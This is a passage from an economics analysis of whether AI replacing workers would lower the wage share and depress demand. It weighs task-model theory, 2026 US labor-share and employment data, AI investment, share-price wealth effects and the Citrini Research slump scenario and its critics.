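The evidence is strongest for domestic demand because the effect on consumption is the most consistent result in the literature, and investment usually doesn't rise enough to make up the loss. A reasonable estimate is that a one-point fall in the wage share reduces domestic demand by 0.1 to 0.4 percent of GDP before the multiplier. Belgium and Denmark are exceptions in Onaran and Obst's estimates.

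Trade can cancel or reverse the effect of a loss of that size on a single country's total demand. The US trades little relative to its size, so whether it is wage-led depends largely on domestic demand. Small open economies are harder to classify than their reputation suggests. Onaran and Obst find the Netherlands wage-led, while Dominy and an earlier structural study by Eckhard Hein and Lena Vogel find it profit-led. Denmark is profit-led in Onaran and Obst's estimates but weakly wage-led in Erik Bengtsson and Stockhammer's study of 1900 to 2010.

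The evidence is weakest for the first two years, which is when a rapid fall in the wage share would do its damage, if it does any. Most VARs point to profit-led demand over this period, but an ordinary recession can also distort these estimates most easily. If Blecker is right about the order of events, exports and investment could keep demand strong for a year or two before consumption weakened, so good sales soon after a fall in the wage share would be a poor guide to later demand.

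## Whether AI substitution acts like a fall in the wage share

The estimates so far show how demand changes when the wage share falls. They apply to AI substitution only if AI lowers the wage share and households and firms respond much as they did to earlier falls, most of which had other causes.

### What automation does to wages

To work out how automation affects pay, many economists start from the task model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed in the late 2010s. It treats production as a list of tasks. An insurer, for example, has to read a claim, estimate the damage and talk to the customer. Machines do some tasks and people do the others. In the simplest version, buyers spend the same amount on every task, so the wage share equals the share of tasks that people do. The wage share is also the real wage divided by output per worker, which gives

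real wage = share of tasks that people do × output per worker

Automation pushes these two terms in opposite directions. When a machine takes over a task, people have fewer left to do, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. But firms automate only if the machine is cheaper, so output per worker rises. This productivity effect raises the demand for labor in the tasks people still do.

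Suppose people do 60 of 100 tasks, output per worker is 100, and the wage is 60, so the wage share is 60 percent. AI then takes over six of their tasks, and the wage share drops to 54 percent however much the AI costs. If AI does those tasks for 30 percent less than people did, output per worker rises by only about 2 percent and the wage falls to 55. If AI does them for a tenth of the cost, output per worker rises by about 15 percent and the wage rises to 62. Real wages can therefore rise while the wage share falls, as long as they grow more slowly than productivity. In this example, they rise only if AI costs less than about a sixth as much as the people it replaces.

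Acemoglu and Restrepo worry most about "so-so technologies", which are just good enough to replace people but save little money. For a given set of tasks, mediocre AI is therefore worse for wages than excellent AI, but excellent AI would probably take over more tasks.

These figures assume a fixed stock of machines. If firms could buy as many machines as they wanted at the same price, labor would be the only scarce input, and competition would pass the savings on to workers as higher real wages, even with a so-so technology. Data centers and power stations take years to build, so a fixed stock is the better assumption for a rapid change.

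The wage share can also recover when people take up new tasks, such as auditing the machines' decisions, because people then do a larger share of all tasks. If six new tasks for people replaced six old ones done by machines, the wage share would return to 60 percent. AI therefore lowers the wage share only if it takes over tasks faster than people find new ones. Cheaper AI in tasks that machines already do raises output and wages without displacing anyone.

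The assumption of equal spending on every task also matters. If AI makes drafting contracts almost free but every deal still needs a human negotiator, a larger share of the client's bill goes to the negotiator, and the wage share falls by less than we would predict from the number of automated tasks.

The simple model also assumes that everyone finds work and that firms sell all they produce, so it can't show whether automation causes a slump. In the model, displaced workers move into the remaining tasks, and wages adjust until firms hire them all. If wages adjust slowly, some workers stay unemployed. The wage share is the same either way, but when some are unemployed, a smaller group bears most of the loss.

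### The labor share in late 2026

In the United States, the wage share is falling while real wages rise. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and real hourly pay grew by 1.0 percent. The labor share was 53.0 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It fell by 1.6 percent over the year, or nearly 0.9 percentage points, according to the bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series.

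About two-thirds of that fall came from pay lagging behind productivity. The rest came from businesses' prices rising faster than consumer prices, which the Bureau uses to calculate real pay. Labor costs per unit of output rose by 2.4 percent, so businesses' prices must have risen by about 4 percent. American firms have therefore not become cheaper for foreign customers, and the fall looks more like wider margins than lower labor costs. Some of the wider margin doesn't reach owners, because output at market prices includes tariffs and sales taxes, and firms must set aside some income to replace computers that wear out quickly.

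A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, also fell, reaching 49.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half. The measure covers the whole economy, including government, but does not adjust for the self-employed.

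Most of the decline in the labor share came before generative AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) gives a share of 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 and mostly 54 to 57 percent since 2010. The Federal Reserve official Michael Barr said the fall began in 2001, in a speech reported in *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026). The economist Gregory Daco, interviewed in *Fortune*'s *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), argues that the recent productivity gains also predate AI. Still, a fall of 0.9 points in a year is over four times the average pace since 1960. AI may have contributed to that acceleration, but so may tariffs, inflation or a weaker bargaining position for workers, and the labor share alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

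European figures are even less informative about AI. The European Commission's wage share for the fifteen older EU members has always moved within a narrow range. The series is annual, so it would be slow to show a change that began in 2025 or 2026. Its level is not comparable with the American 53 percent, because it is measured at factor cost and covers the whole economy.

### Young workers, layoffs and AI use

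If AI were already replacing labor on a large scale, employment should have weakened in the occupations most exposed to it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for this in payroll records from ADP in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026). They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees each month, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

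They found no widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 percent in these firms overall and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, and this gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The declines are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

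Neither high interest rates nor remote work easily explains the age pattern or the concentration in automated work, which makes AI a plausible cause. But the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for differences in education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data. The sample also contains only firms that survived the whole period, which makes overall employment look stronger than it was. In their companion summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say they cannot yet tell definitively whether AI is responsible.

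Even if it is, the effect on the wage share is small. Suppose, for illustration, that people aged 22 to 25 earn 5 percent of all wages, and that exposed occupations account for two-fifths of that. A 19 percent shortfall then removes about 0.4 percent of the wage bill, or 0.2 points of a labor share of 53 percent, even if none of the people affected found other work. The gap took more than three years to open, while the labor share fell by more than four times that 0.2 points in the last year alone. AI could still be lowering the wage share by holding back pay, but base pay in exposed jobs has adjusted much less than employment. The ADP base pay figures exclude bonuses and stock.

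Layoff announcements look more dramatic. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Its *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counts 75,321 cuts announced in November 2026. Employers attributed 20,992 of them to AI, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. That was more than 16 times the October figure, so a few large announcements can change the monthly count sharply. From January to November, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, which was 21 percent of all announced cuts and 160 percent more than a year earlier.

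The 21 percent share is so high partly because other layoffs declined. According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), total announced cuts in the first eleven months were 41 percent lower than in 2025. If total cuts had matched 2025's, the AI share would have been about 12 percent. Unemployment was 4.1 percent in October, and the 142,393 jobs are less than a tenth of 1 percent of the roughly 160 million jobs in the US.

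These announcements also don't measure substitution. An employer may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales, and some plans run for years, such as Procter & Gamble's plan to cut its product supply staff by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a sensible test from Challenger and the labor data firm Lightcast: a layoff plan has to specify the work that AI changes. Announcements can also miss substitution, because a firm that stops hiring graduates announces no layoffs. The November figures do suggest that the practice is spreading, since many of the employers that cited AI were insurers and makers of consumer products.

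Adoption rates are even weaker evidence. Surveys cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues put adoption among US workers at nearly 50 percent by 2025, but an accountant who asks a chatbot to check a formula and a firm that closes its accounts department both count as users. The first premise therefore remains plausible as a forecast, but on the evidence available in late 2026, AI has caused at most a small part of the fall in the wage share.

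### Three ways to lose one point of the wage share

The wage share can fall for different reasons. In an economy with a real wage of 60 and output per worker of 100, each of the following changes lowers the wage share from 60 to 59 percent.

| Cause | Real wage | Output per worker | Firms' prices | Exports | Jobs if sales stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay cuts | 59 | 100 | Fall somewhat | Rise | No change |
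| Wider margins | 59 | 100 | Rise | Fall | No change |
| Automation | 60 | 101.7 | Fall if firms pass on savings | Rise if prices fall | Down 1.7% |

The last column matters most for a forecast about AI. If sales don't change, everyone keeps their job when pay cuts lower the wage share, but firms need 1.7 percent fewer workers when automation lowers it. Several large economies were close to neutral in the country estimates, and automation would still reduce employment there unless something else increased sales.

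The older estimates also overstate how much automation would raise exports, because they base the gain on the fall in labor costs per unit of output. A firm that saves a dollar of wages by spending 70 cents on AI cuts its total costs by only 30 cents, so it can't lower its prices as much as the fall in labor costs implies. A forecast using the old coefficients would therefore overestimate demand in a country that adopted AI while others didn't. This error shrinks as AI gets cheaper.

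Another result from US data points the other way. Stamegna's *Induced innovation, the distributive cycle, and the changing pattern of labour productivity* separates the labor share into real wages and productivity, and estimates how both interacted with output and employment between 1948 and 2019. Before 1985, the US shows the usual Goodwin pattern, but it comes largely from changes in productivity and much less from changes in wages. Output tended to rise after productivity improved, and the labor share fell at the same time because wages did not keep up immediately.

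Stamegna found much the same in a second version of the model, which lets output affect productivity within the quarter, as Cauvel recommends. The two studies differ on whether the profit-led pattern survives, but productivity is crucial to it in both. Neither gives much reason to expect that cutting wages would increase demand.

Stamegna finds that past technology shocks that lowered the labor share tended to raise output. AI is also a technology shock, so this result weakens the case for expecting a slump. However, the model cannot distinguish technology that helps workers from technology that replaces them, and earlier productivity gains included many of both kinds. Higher output also need not mean more jobs. In a New Keynesian explanation that Stamegna reviews, firms are slow to lower their prices after a productivity gain, so demand grows less than productivity and they can meet it with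 fewer workers. Since the mid-1980s, US productivity has tended to rise when employment falls.

### Whose wages AI replaces

Managers' pay counts toward the wage share, although managers probably save a larger part of their pay than other workers do. Their pay also rises as a share of output in a recession, because firms keep most of their managers. This can make demand look profit-led when it is not.

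Lilian Nogueira Rolim tested this with annual US data for 1967 to 2010 (reviewed in Hansen 2024, *Demand Regimes and the Business-Cycle*). Demand appeared profit-led when Rolim used the total wage share. But when Rolim split the wage share in two, a higher share for ordinary workers increased capacity utilization.

Hansen repeated the exercise with quarterly German data for 2007 to 2021 and got a different result. A higher share for ordinary workers reduced demand more than a higher share for supervisors did. The effect was still negative but weaker when Hansen allowed utilization to affect wages immediately. Those fifteen years include the financial crisis and the pandemic, so a few unusual quarters may dominate the result. During both, the German government subsidized the wages of many workers on reduced hours. The US and German findings are not enough to establish how much the type of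 worker matters.

The theory is clearer about consumption. If a dollar moves from a manager's salary to retained profits, consumption falls because managers spend some of their income and companies don't consume, but it falls by less than if the dollar had come from an ordinary worker. Suppose ordinary workers spend 60 cents of an extra dollar, managers 40 cents and owners 15 cents. Replacing an ordinary worker then lowers consumption by 45 cents per dollar of lost pay, compared with 25 cents for a manager. The old coefficients reflect an average wage earner, so they overstate the loss if AI mainly replaces well-paid people.

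Whether it will is uncertain. Jason Furman was a junior staff member at the White House Council of Economic Advisers in the 1990s and its chair under President Obama. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he says he thinks AI could do 95 percent of the junior job but not the chair's, which is mostly meetings, speeches and testimony. By his account, about ten people with AI could now do most of the work of the council's staff of 35. Many of the other 25 would be highly educated but early in their careers, with few savings. The ADP data also show young workers losing ground first. These workers probably spend most of what they earn, so the old coefficients may understate the loss. If AI moves on to senior staff, the coefficients become more likely to overstate it.

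### Investment in AI, and where the equipment comes from

If AI lowers the wage share, it does so during a huge investment program, unlike a union defeat, which lowers the share without giving firms a reason to build data centers. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes a projection by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of US GDP a year. In the model of saving and investment, most of this spending belongs in g0, the part of investment that doesn't depend on current margins or sales.

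The AI buildout adds much less to US demand than its size suggests. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) simulates the buildout with FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that 75 percent of this spending goes to imports, with the share ranging from about 10 percent for construction to 90 percent for computers. That leaves about 0.3 percent of GDP for American producers. After the multiplier and the effect of slightly higher interest rates, the total gain in GDP is also about 0.3 percent, and unemployment is 0.1 percentage points lower.

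Trade data suggest the gain could be even smaller. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn finds that computer and software investment directly added about as much to recent GDP growth as was subtracted for imports of computers and chips. This count leaves out data center construction, which is mostly domestic.

A forecast that used only the old coefficients would underestimate US demand while the buildout lasts, by around 0.3 percent of GDP on Furman's figures. The error is larger for countries that make the chips and servers, because much of the spending goes to them. If the buildout stopped after AI had displaced many workers, demand would lose this support when it was most useful.

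The boom may also cause future studies that include these years to overestimate how much investment responds to profits. Investment has risen while the wage share has fallen, and an equation that leaves out enthusiasm for AI could attribute the extra investment to higher profits. The rest of private investment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, according to Furman, so it shows no sign of responding to higher profits.

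### Share prices and spending by the wealthy

Rising share prices have probably added more to US demand than investment in data centers has. In *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, a study for the Banque de France, Bigot and Espic (2026) estimated how income, credit, unemployment and wealth affected US consumption from 1990 to 2019, then applied the results to later years. They conclude that growing household wealth accounted for about half of the 2.1 percent rise in consumption in 2025. Chinn reports in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) that the calculation assumes people spend about 2.7 cents of each extra dollar of share wealth. Di Maggio and colleagues found a similar figure for richer Swedish shareholders.

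The sums are large enough to make the conclusion believable. US households' shareholdings grew by $10.31 trillion during 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). At 2.7 cents of spending per dollar of added wealth, that adds nearly $280 billion to annual spending, or somewhat more than 1 percent of consumption. Part of the increase in share prices is unrelated to AI, but Furman notes that seven companies at the center of the AI buildout account for about two-fifths of the rise in US public companies' value since ChatGPT appeared.

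This matters for the older estimates because share prices depend on future profits as well as current ones. Suppose annual profits after tax rise by a dollar and investors expect the rise to last. If they pay 25 times annual profits for shares, their wealth rises by $25, and at 2.7 cents per dollar they spend about 68 cents more a year. Onaran and Galanis estimated that Americans spend only about 15 cents of an extra dollar of profits. The gap is partly misleading because share prices also rose with profits in the years they studied, so their estimate already includes some of this effect. Much of the extra profit may also go to foreign owners or owners of unlisted companies. But when investors expect a permanent shift toward profits, as they might with AI, the older estimates probably overstate the fall in US consumption.

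That support can disappear quickly. In Furman's simulation, the buildout and the stock market together have raised GDP by about 0.6 percent, and losing both would lower growth by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter point in the year after. This would not cause a recession by itself. Chinn reaches a similar conclusion about a fall in share prices but warns that a disorderly fall could create enough uncertainty to reduce spending further.

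Share prices might not fall as AI displaced workers, because large-scale displacement would be good evidence that AI works, and investors would have less reason to sell. The bad combination would be widespread displacement and competition so fierce that no AI company makes much money. Customers would then benefit from lower prices, but shareholders would be disappointed.

The correction for share prices matters mainly in the US, because European households hold much less of their wealth in shares. Bigot and Espic report that shares made up nearly 40 percent of gross household wealth in the US in 2025 but only 15 percent in France, where most of those shares are in unlisted companies.

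### Profits that end up in another country

The older studies assume that income lost by a country's workers goes mostly to its own firms, which then spend or invest some of it at home. AI could send more of that income abroad. Suppose a German insurer spends €6 on an AI subscription for every €10 it cuts from wages. If it buys the subscription from a German company with hardly any staff, German profits rise by about €10, of which the insurer gets €4 and the AI company gets €6. If it buys from an American company, German profits rise by only €4, and the other €6 goes to the US.

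The measured wage share does not fully show this. In the first case, it falls from 60 to 50 percent. In the second, German workers lose the same amount, but German income also shrinks from 100 to 94, so the wage share falls only to about 53 percent. Applying the old coefficients to that smaller fall would underestimate the damage to German demand. It would also wrongly assume that German firms and shareholders have extra profits to spend, when they never received them. The same sale brings the US export income, which a forecast based only on American wages would miss.

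## How much demand a rapid AI displacement could remove

A forecast of lost demand starts with the wages that AI displaces and the part of them that workers get back:

fall in wage share = wage share × part of wage bill displaced × (1 − income replacement rate)

Suppose wages are 60 percent of national income, AI displaces workers who earn 5 percent of all wages, and those workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay in new jobs (the income replacement rate). If output doesn't change, the wage share falls by 0.60 × 0.05 × 0.70, or 2.1 percentage points. If workers spend 40 cents more of an extra dollar than owners do, which is close to the estimates for the US and the euro area, consumption falls by about 0.8 percent of GDP before any multiplier.

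Five percent of the US wage bill corresponds to about 8 million jobs at average pay, more than fifty times the number of job cuts employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026.

The replacement rate, the share of their old pay that displaced workers earn in new jobs, is the hardest number to choose. In the Citrini Research scenario, a product manager loses a $180,000 job, searches for six months and then earns $45,000 driving for Uber, a replacement rate of 25 percent. If nobody in the earlier example found other work, the wage share would fall by 3 points and consumption by 1.2 percent of GDP. If workers recovered 80 percent of their pay, the wage share would fall by 0.6 points and consumption by about 0.2 percent of GDP. Unemployment benefits also support spending, but they don't raise the wage share, so a forecast has to count them separately.

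### A three-point fall in the wage share

The published coefficients include more than consumption. The table applies them to a three-point fall, which is the case where nobody finds other work.

| Source | What the figure measures | Multiplier included? | Effect (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onaran and Galanis | US GDP, when wage shares fall in thirteen economies | Yes | −2.8 |
| Onaran and Galanis | World GDP, in the same case | Yes | −1.1 |
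| Dammerer and colleagues | Domestic demand, average of 360 estimates | No | −0.8 |
| Dammerer and colleagues | Total demand when one country's wage share falls, average of 218 estimates | No | +0.4 |

The signs differ mainly because of trade. The last row includes what a country gains in trade when only its own labor costs fall, and most of that gain disappears in the simulation by Onaran and Galanis, where its trading partners' labor costs fall too. The last row's average also includes countries outside the OECD, where demand is usually more profit-led. The estimate is also very imprecise, since the standard deviation in Dammerer and colleagues for a three-point fall is 1.6 percent, four times the average effect.

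The +0.4 figure is wrong for AI that spreads through the rich countries at the same time. It might suit a country that automated well ahead of its trading partners, but even then the old coefficients overstate the gain in exports, because firms have to pay for the AI.

The US loss is large partly because of the multiplier. A three-point fall in the wage share takes about 1.3 percent of GDP out of US spending in the first round, including the effect of cheaper foreign goods. The multiplier of 2.1 raises that to 2.7 percent, and weaker foreign incomes account for the rest of the loss. Onaran and Galanis leave out taxes and benefits, which reduce the fall in spending in every later round. With a multiplier of 1.5, the loss would be about 1.9 percent.

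The earlier evidence suggests that each one-point fall in the wage share lowers domestic demand by 0.1 to 0.4 percent of GDP before the multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, a three-point fall would reduce demand by 0.5 to 1.8 percent of GDP. About 1 percent is a reasonable middle figure for a rich country whose neighbors are automating too, and the US would probably lose more. A loss of that size could turn slow growth into a recession if it came within a single year, but it would be hard to notice if it were spread over five.

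In this example, the fall in demand threatens fewer jobs than the displacement itself. AI directly displaces 5 percent of paid work, and a 1 percent fall in sales might eliminate roughly another 1 percent.

### Why a ten-point fall is beyond the data

In the Citrini Research scenario, labor's share of US GDP falls from 56 percent in 2024 to 46 percent four years later. Multiplying the same coefficients by this ten-point fall gives a loss of 9.2 percent for the US and 3.6 percent for the world, or a gain of 1.4 percent if one uses the average for total demand, but none of these estimates is very reliable.

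In the data that Onaran and Galanis used, the US wage share ended about 6 points below its peak, after declining for more than two decades. In western Europe, the wage share took three decades to fall ten points. The coefficients describe how households and firms responded, on average, to small yearly changes, and a ten-point fall in four years could change those responses. Households that can absorb a small loss of income might default on their mortgages after a large one. Firms with record margins but few customers might stop responding to margins at all. Either change would make the loss larger than the coefficients imply. Any government would probably spend more or cut taxes if output fell by 9 percent, which would reduce the loss, but we can't use past responses to much smaller shocks to predict how far that would go.

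### A model in which output falls by 7 percent

Fornaro and Wolf calculate a much larger loss from a fall of only three points, using a theoretical model of an economy without foreign trade. As in the simple task model, the capital share, J, equals the share of tasks that machines perform. Workers spend all their income. Owners value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it buys, so they save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Wages adjust slowly, so unemployment can persist when sales are weak. The central bank holds the real interest rate, r, fixed.

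Output, Y, has to equal total spending:

Y = (1 − J) Y + owners' consumption + investment

The first term on the right is the wage bill, all of which workers spend. Subtracting it from both sides leaves

J Y = owners' consumption + investment

Capital income therefore equals what owners consume and firms invest, much as in Kalecki's theory of profits. Owners' consumption depends on their wealth, which is the value of the capital stock. At a fixed interest rate that value is J Y/(r + d), where d is the fraction of capital that wears out each year. Investment replaces the worn-out capital, so it is d times the same amount. Everything on the right-hand side now depends on J Y, and J doesn't appear anywhere on its own. Because owners' consumption rises less than in proportion to their wealth, only one positive value of J Y solves the equation. When automation raises J, J Y has to stay where it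 was, so

new output / old output = old J / new J

Suppose output is 100 and the capital share is 40 percent, so capital income is 40. If the capital share rises to 43 percent, capital income is still 40, so output has to fall 7 percent, to 40/0.43, or 93. Wages drop from 60 to 53, nearly 12 percent, while owners' income and consumption stay the same. With Fornaro and Wolf's parameter values, employment falls by about 13 percent.

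In the same example, potential output rises by 10 percent because machines now do some tasks more cheaply than people, but most of this gain requires more capital. With the original capital stock, full employment would raise output by less than 1 percent. Firms have no reason to add capital in the slump, because the effects of better margins and weaker sales on investment exactly cancel out. Output ends up about 15 percent below what it could eventually have reached.

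#### Why the loss is so large

A three-point shift in income from workers to owners lowers GDP by 7 percent here and by 2.8 percent in the US simulation. Most of the difference comes from the assumptions about spending. Fornaro and Wolf assume that owners consume about 1 cent more a year for each extra dollar of wealth. In their model, a lasting extra dollar of yearly capital income adds roughly $5 to owners' wealth, so owners spend about 5 cents of that dollar. Workers spend all of an extra dollar of income, so the gap is 95 cents, compared with 43 cents in Onaran and Galanis's estimates for the US. In the version of the model where investment can't change, a three-point shift reduces spending by 2.9 percent of GDP in the first round, more than twice the US estimate. The multipliers are fairly similar, at about 2.4 here and 2.1 in the US simulation.

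A gap of 95 cents is too wide for a real economy. Many workers save something, many owners consume a good part of their dividends, and displaced workers usually receive benefits. The model has no taxes or benefits to soften the fall. Its fixed interest rate is just as important, because the same shock causes a boom if the central bank maintains full employment.

Some of the model's other simplifications make its estimate too low. People in the model have no mortgages to default on, and they foresee the future correctly after the first surprise, so they don't save more out of fear. Seven percent is therefore not a strict upper limit, but it is a poor central forecast for a three-point fall.

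Fornaro and Wolf call their numbers highly speculative, and they don't describe a slump as the most likely outcome. They chose the 10 percent gain as a compromise between very low and very high published estimates. Daron Acemoglu, whose estimate is at the low end, expects AI to raise output by about 1 percent over a decade and the capital share by 0.3 percentage points. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a shift of that size would reduce output by only 0.7 percent. They also point out that if AI sped up scientific discovery, the prospect of faster growth might increase investment and owners' consumption.

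### The 2028 scenario and its critics

The scenario by Alap Shah and James van Geelen's firm, Citrini Research, adds a feedback loop to job displacement. In one episode, customers of the software company ServiceNow replace 15 percent of their staff with AI and cancel 15 percent of their licenses, because ServiceNow charges for each employee who uses its product. ServiceNow then lays off 15 percent of its own staff and spends the savings on AI. This makes sense for ServiceNow, but its former employees now buy less from other businesses.

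In this scenario, companies keep spending on AI even when sales are weak, because AI replaces a larger expense. A company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Of the $30 million that workers lose, $15 million goes to AI suppliers and $15 million stays with the company as profit. None of the income has vanished, though the phrase "Ghost GDP" may suggest otherwise. Demand falls only to the extent that the companies and their owners spend less of the $30 million than the workers did.

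The essay's claim that this loop has "no natural brake" is stronger than its claim that demand would fall. In such a loop, layoffs reduce sales, and the lost sales lead to more layoffs. The process slows and stops if each round is smaller than the last. With the US coefficient and a 30 percent replacement rate, displacing 1 percent of the wage bill lowers GDP by about 0.4 percent. For the loop to sustain itself, each 1 percent fall in GDP would have to make firms automate another 2.6 percent of the wage bill, in addition to the layoffs of an ordinary recession. The essay gives no evidence of a response that strong.

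One of the essay's figures also looks too high. It attributes about 75 percent of discretionary spending to white-collar workers and says that a 2 percent fall in their employment reduces total discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. But if 2 percent of them stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by only 1.5 percent. The rest would have to come from layoffs concentrated among the best paid, or from people who still have jobs saving more for fear of losing them. The essay mentions this fear, which could plausibly make the loss of demand larger than the wage-share coefficients predict.

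The size of the slump is less far-fetched than the speed at which the labor share falls. A ten-point fall could well do enormous damage, but it would take eleven years even at the unusually fast pace of the year to the third quarter of 2026, when the US labor share fell by 0.9 points. The scenario also has real wages falling for most of 2026 in both white-collar and blue-collar work, whereas average real hourly pay in US businesses rose by 1 percent.

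#### Lower prices and costly computing

Two days after the essay appeared, Flight (2026) replied on behalf of the trading firm Citadel Securities in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*. Flight noted that unemployment was 4.28 percent and that job postings for software engineers had risen 11 percent in a year. This was a fair answer to anyone who thought the collapse had begun, but figures for early 2026 could not refute a scenario about 2028.

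Flight's better argument is that replacing office work on a large scale would take far more computing power than firms use now. The price of computing would rise, and firms would keep employing people wherever people were cheaper. Flight writes in the note for Citadel Securities that "recursive capability does not imply recursive adoption." The size of this effect depends on how much computing a job takes. In the essay, an AI agent costs $200 a month and the product manager it replaces costs $15,000, so the agent's cost could rise 75-fold before the manager became cheaper. Higher computing prices would matter much more for work that needs many agents running all day.

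Flight also treats automation as a gain in supply, which lowers prices and leaves customers with more to spend. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Flight's argument that the scenario requires labor income to collapse and owners to spend none of their gains. These conditions are stricter than necessary, since demand can fall even if owners spend much of their gains, unless lower prices or something else makes up the difference.

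A model by Imas can be used to calculate the amount that lower prices would have to add to spending. It divides spending into a baseline amount, which rises when prices fall, and an amount that depends on income. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar of income and owners spend 20. With a labor share of 60 percent, the average is 62 cents, and baseline spending of 38 supports output of 38/(1 − 0.62), or 100.

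In Imas's extreme example, AI cuts the labor share to 5 percent and prices by 30 percent. The average amount spent from each dollar of income falls to 23.5 cents. Baseline spending rises only to 40, because people already have most of what they want, and output drops to about 52. By the same equation, keeping output at 100 would require baseline spending to rise by 5.5 percent if the labor share fell by three percentage points, and by 18 percent if it fell by ten.

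Imas says advanced AI will probably not make the economy shrink, because the labor share is likely to fall gradually, people keep finding new things to want, and governments would step in. These are good reasons to doubt the extreme example, but they are less reassuring about a moderate fall in the labor share. If baseline spending rose only to 40, output in the model would shrink as soon as the labor share dropped below 57 percent. This version of the model exaggerates how easily output falls because it leaves out investment. When Imas adds investment, it would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent to offset the collapse in the extreme example. A three-point fall in the labor share would require a far smaller increase.

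#### A historical comparison

Lichtenberg also describes a milder alternative, which the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky raised in an exchange with the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong. In late eighteenth- and early nineteenth-century Britain, output per person grew while wages stagnated. The economic historian Robert Allen named this the Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, and thinks the US and Britain have been in another one since the early 1970s.

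Armstrong suggested that more nuance of this kind could support the Citrini scenario. The comparison supports the scenario's claim that workers fall behind. But output kept growing in both periods, which is evidence against a collapse in demand, at least when the wage share falls slowly enough for investment, exports or borrowing to fill the gap.

### What speed adds

In Fornaro and Wolf's model, faster automation at a fixed interest rate brings the loss of output sooner but does not change its final size. They assume that half of the remaining change takes place each year, so output is 3.6 percent lower in the first year and eventually 7 percent lower. In reality speed matters more, because displaced workers can find other jobs but need time to do so.

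Suppose they recover nothing in the first year, 30 percent of their lost pay in the second, 60 percent in the third and 80 percent from then on. AI displaces 5 percent of the wage bill, either all at once or at 1 percent a year for five years. The wage share is then below its starting point by the following number of percentage points:

| Year | All in the first year | Spread over five years |
|---|---|---|
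| 1 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The wage share ends 0.6 points lower in both cases, since in the slower one it rises after the fifth year. But the worst year is twice as bad when the displacement comes all at once. If workers spend 40 cents more of each dollar of income than owners do, consumption in the worst year is down by 1.2 percent of GDP, compared with 0.6 percent in the slower case.

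This comparison probably understates the difference, because the replacement rate is also likely to be lower when displacement is fast. Imas notes that when automatic exchanges replaced telephone operators, the operators could move to other sectors, and the rest of the economy carried on. If AI takes over work in several sectors within a few years, displaced workers have fewer sectors to move to and compete for the same jobs. In the Citrini scenario, former office workers crowd into delivery and driving and push down pay there, so people whose work AI hasn't taken over also have less to spend.

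Lower prices may also come late. An insurer that replaces its claims department saves on wages from the next payday, but it may keep the savings as profit until a competitor cuts premiums. US businesses' prices were still rising by about 4 percent a year in late 2026, even as labor's share of their income fell.

New investment also takes time. A data center takes years to plan and build, and a firm with a new product needs time to find customers. Even in the full-employment version of Fornaro and Wolf's model, workers' consumption falls at first and passes its old level only once the economy has built up more capital. In the meantime, an investment boom replaces the lost demand. If investment were slower to start, or went mostly into imported equipment, much of that demand would not be replaced.

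Flight predicts that adoption will follow an S-curve, with a slow start, a faster middle and a slow finish. That makes the early years less dangerous than the essay suggests, but adoption can be very fast in the middle, and a slow start is little help in predicting how fast.

Debt makes a fast loss of income harder to absorb. A household that earns $10,000 a month after tax and pays $4,000 of it on its mortgage has $6,000 left for everything else. If its income falls by 30 percent, it has only $3,000 left, so it has to cut its other spending by half unless it draws on savings. With several years' warning, it could move somewhere cheaper or pay down the loan.

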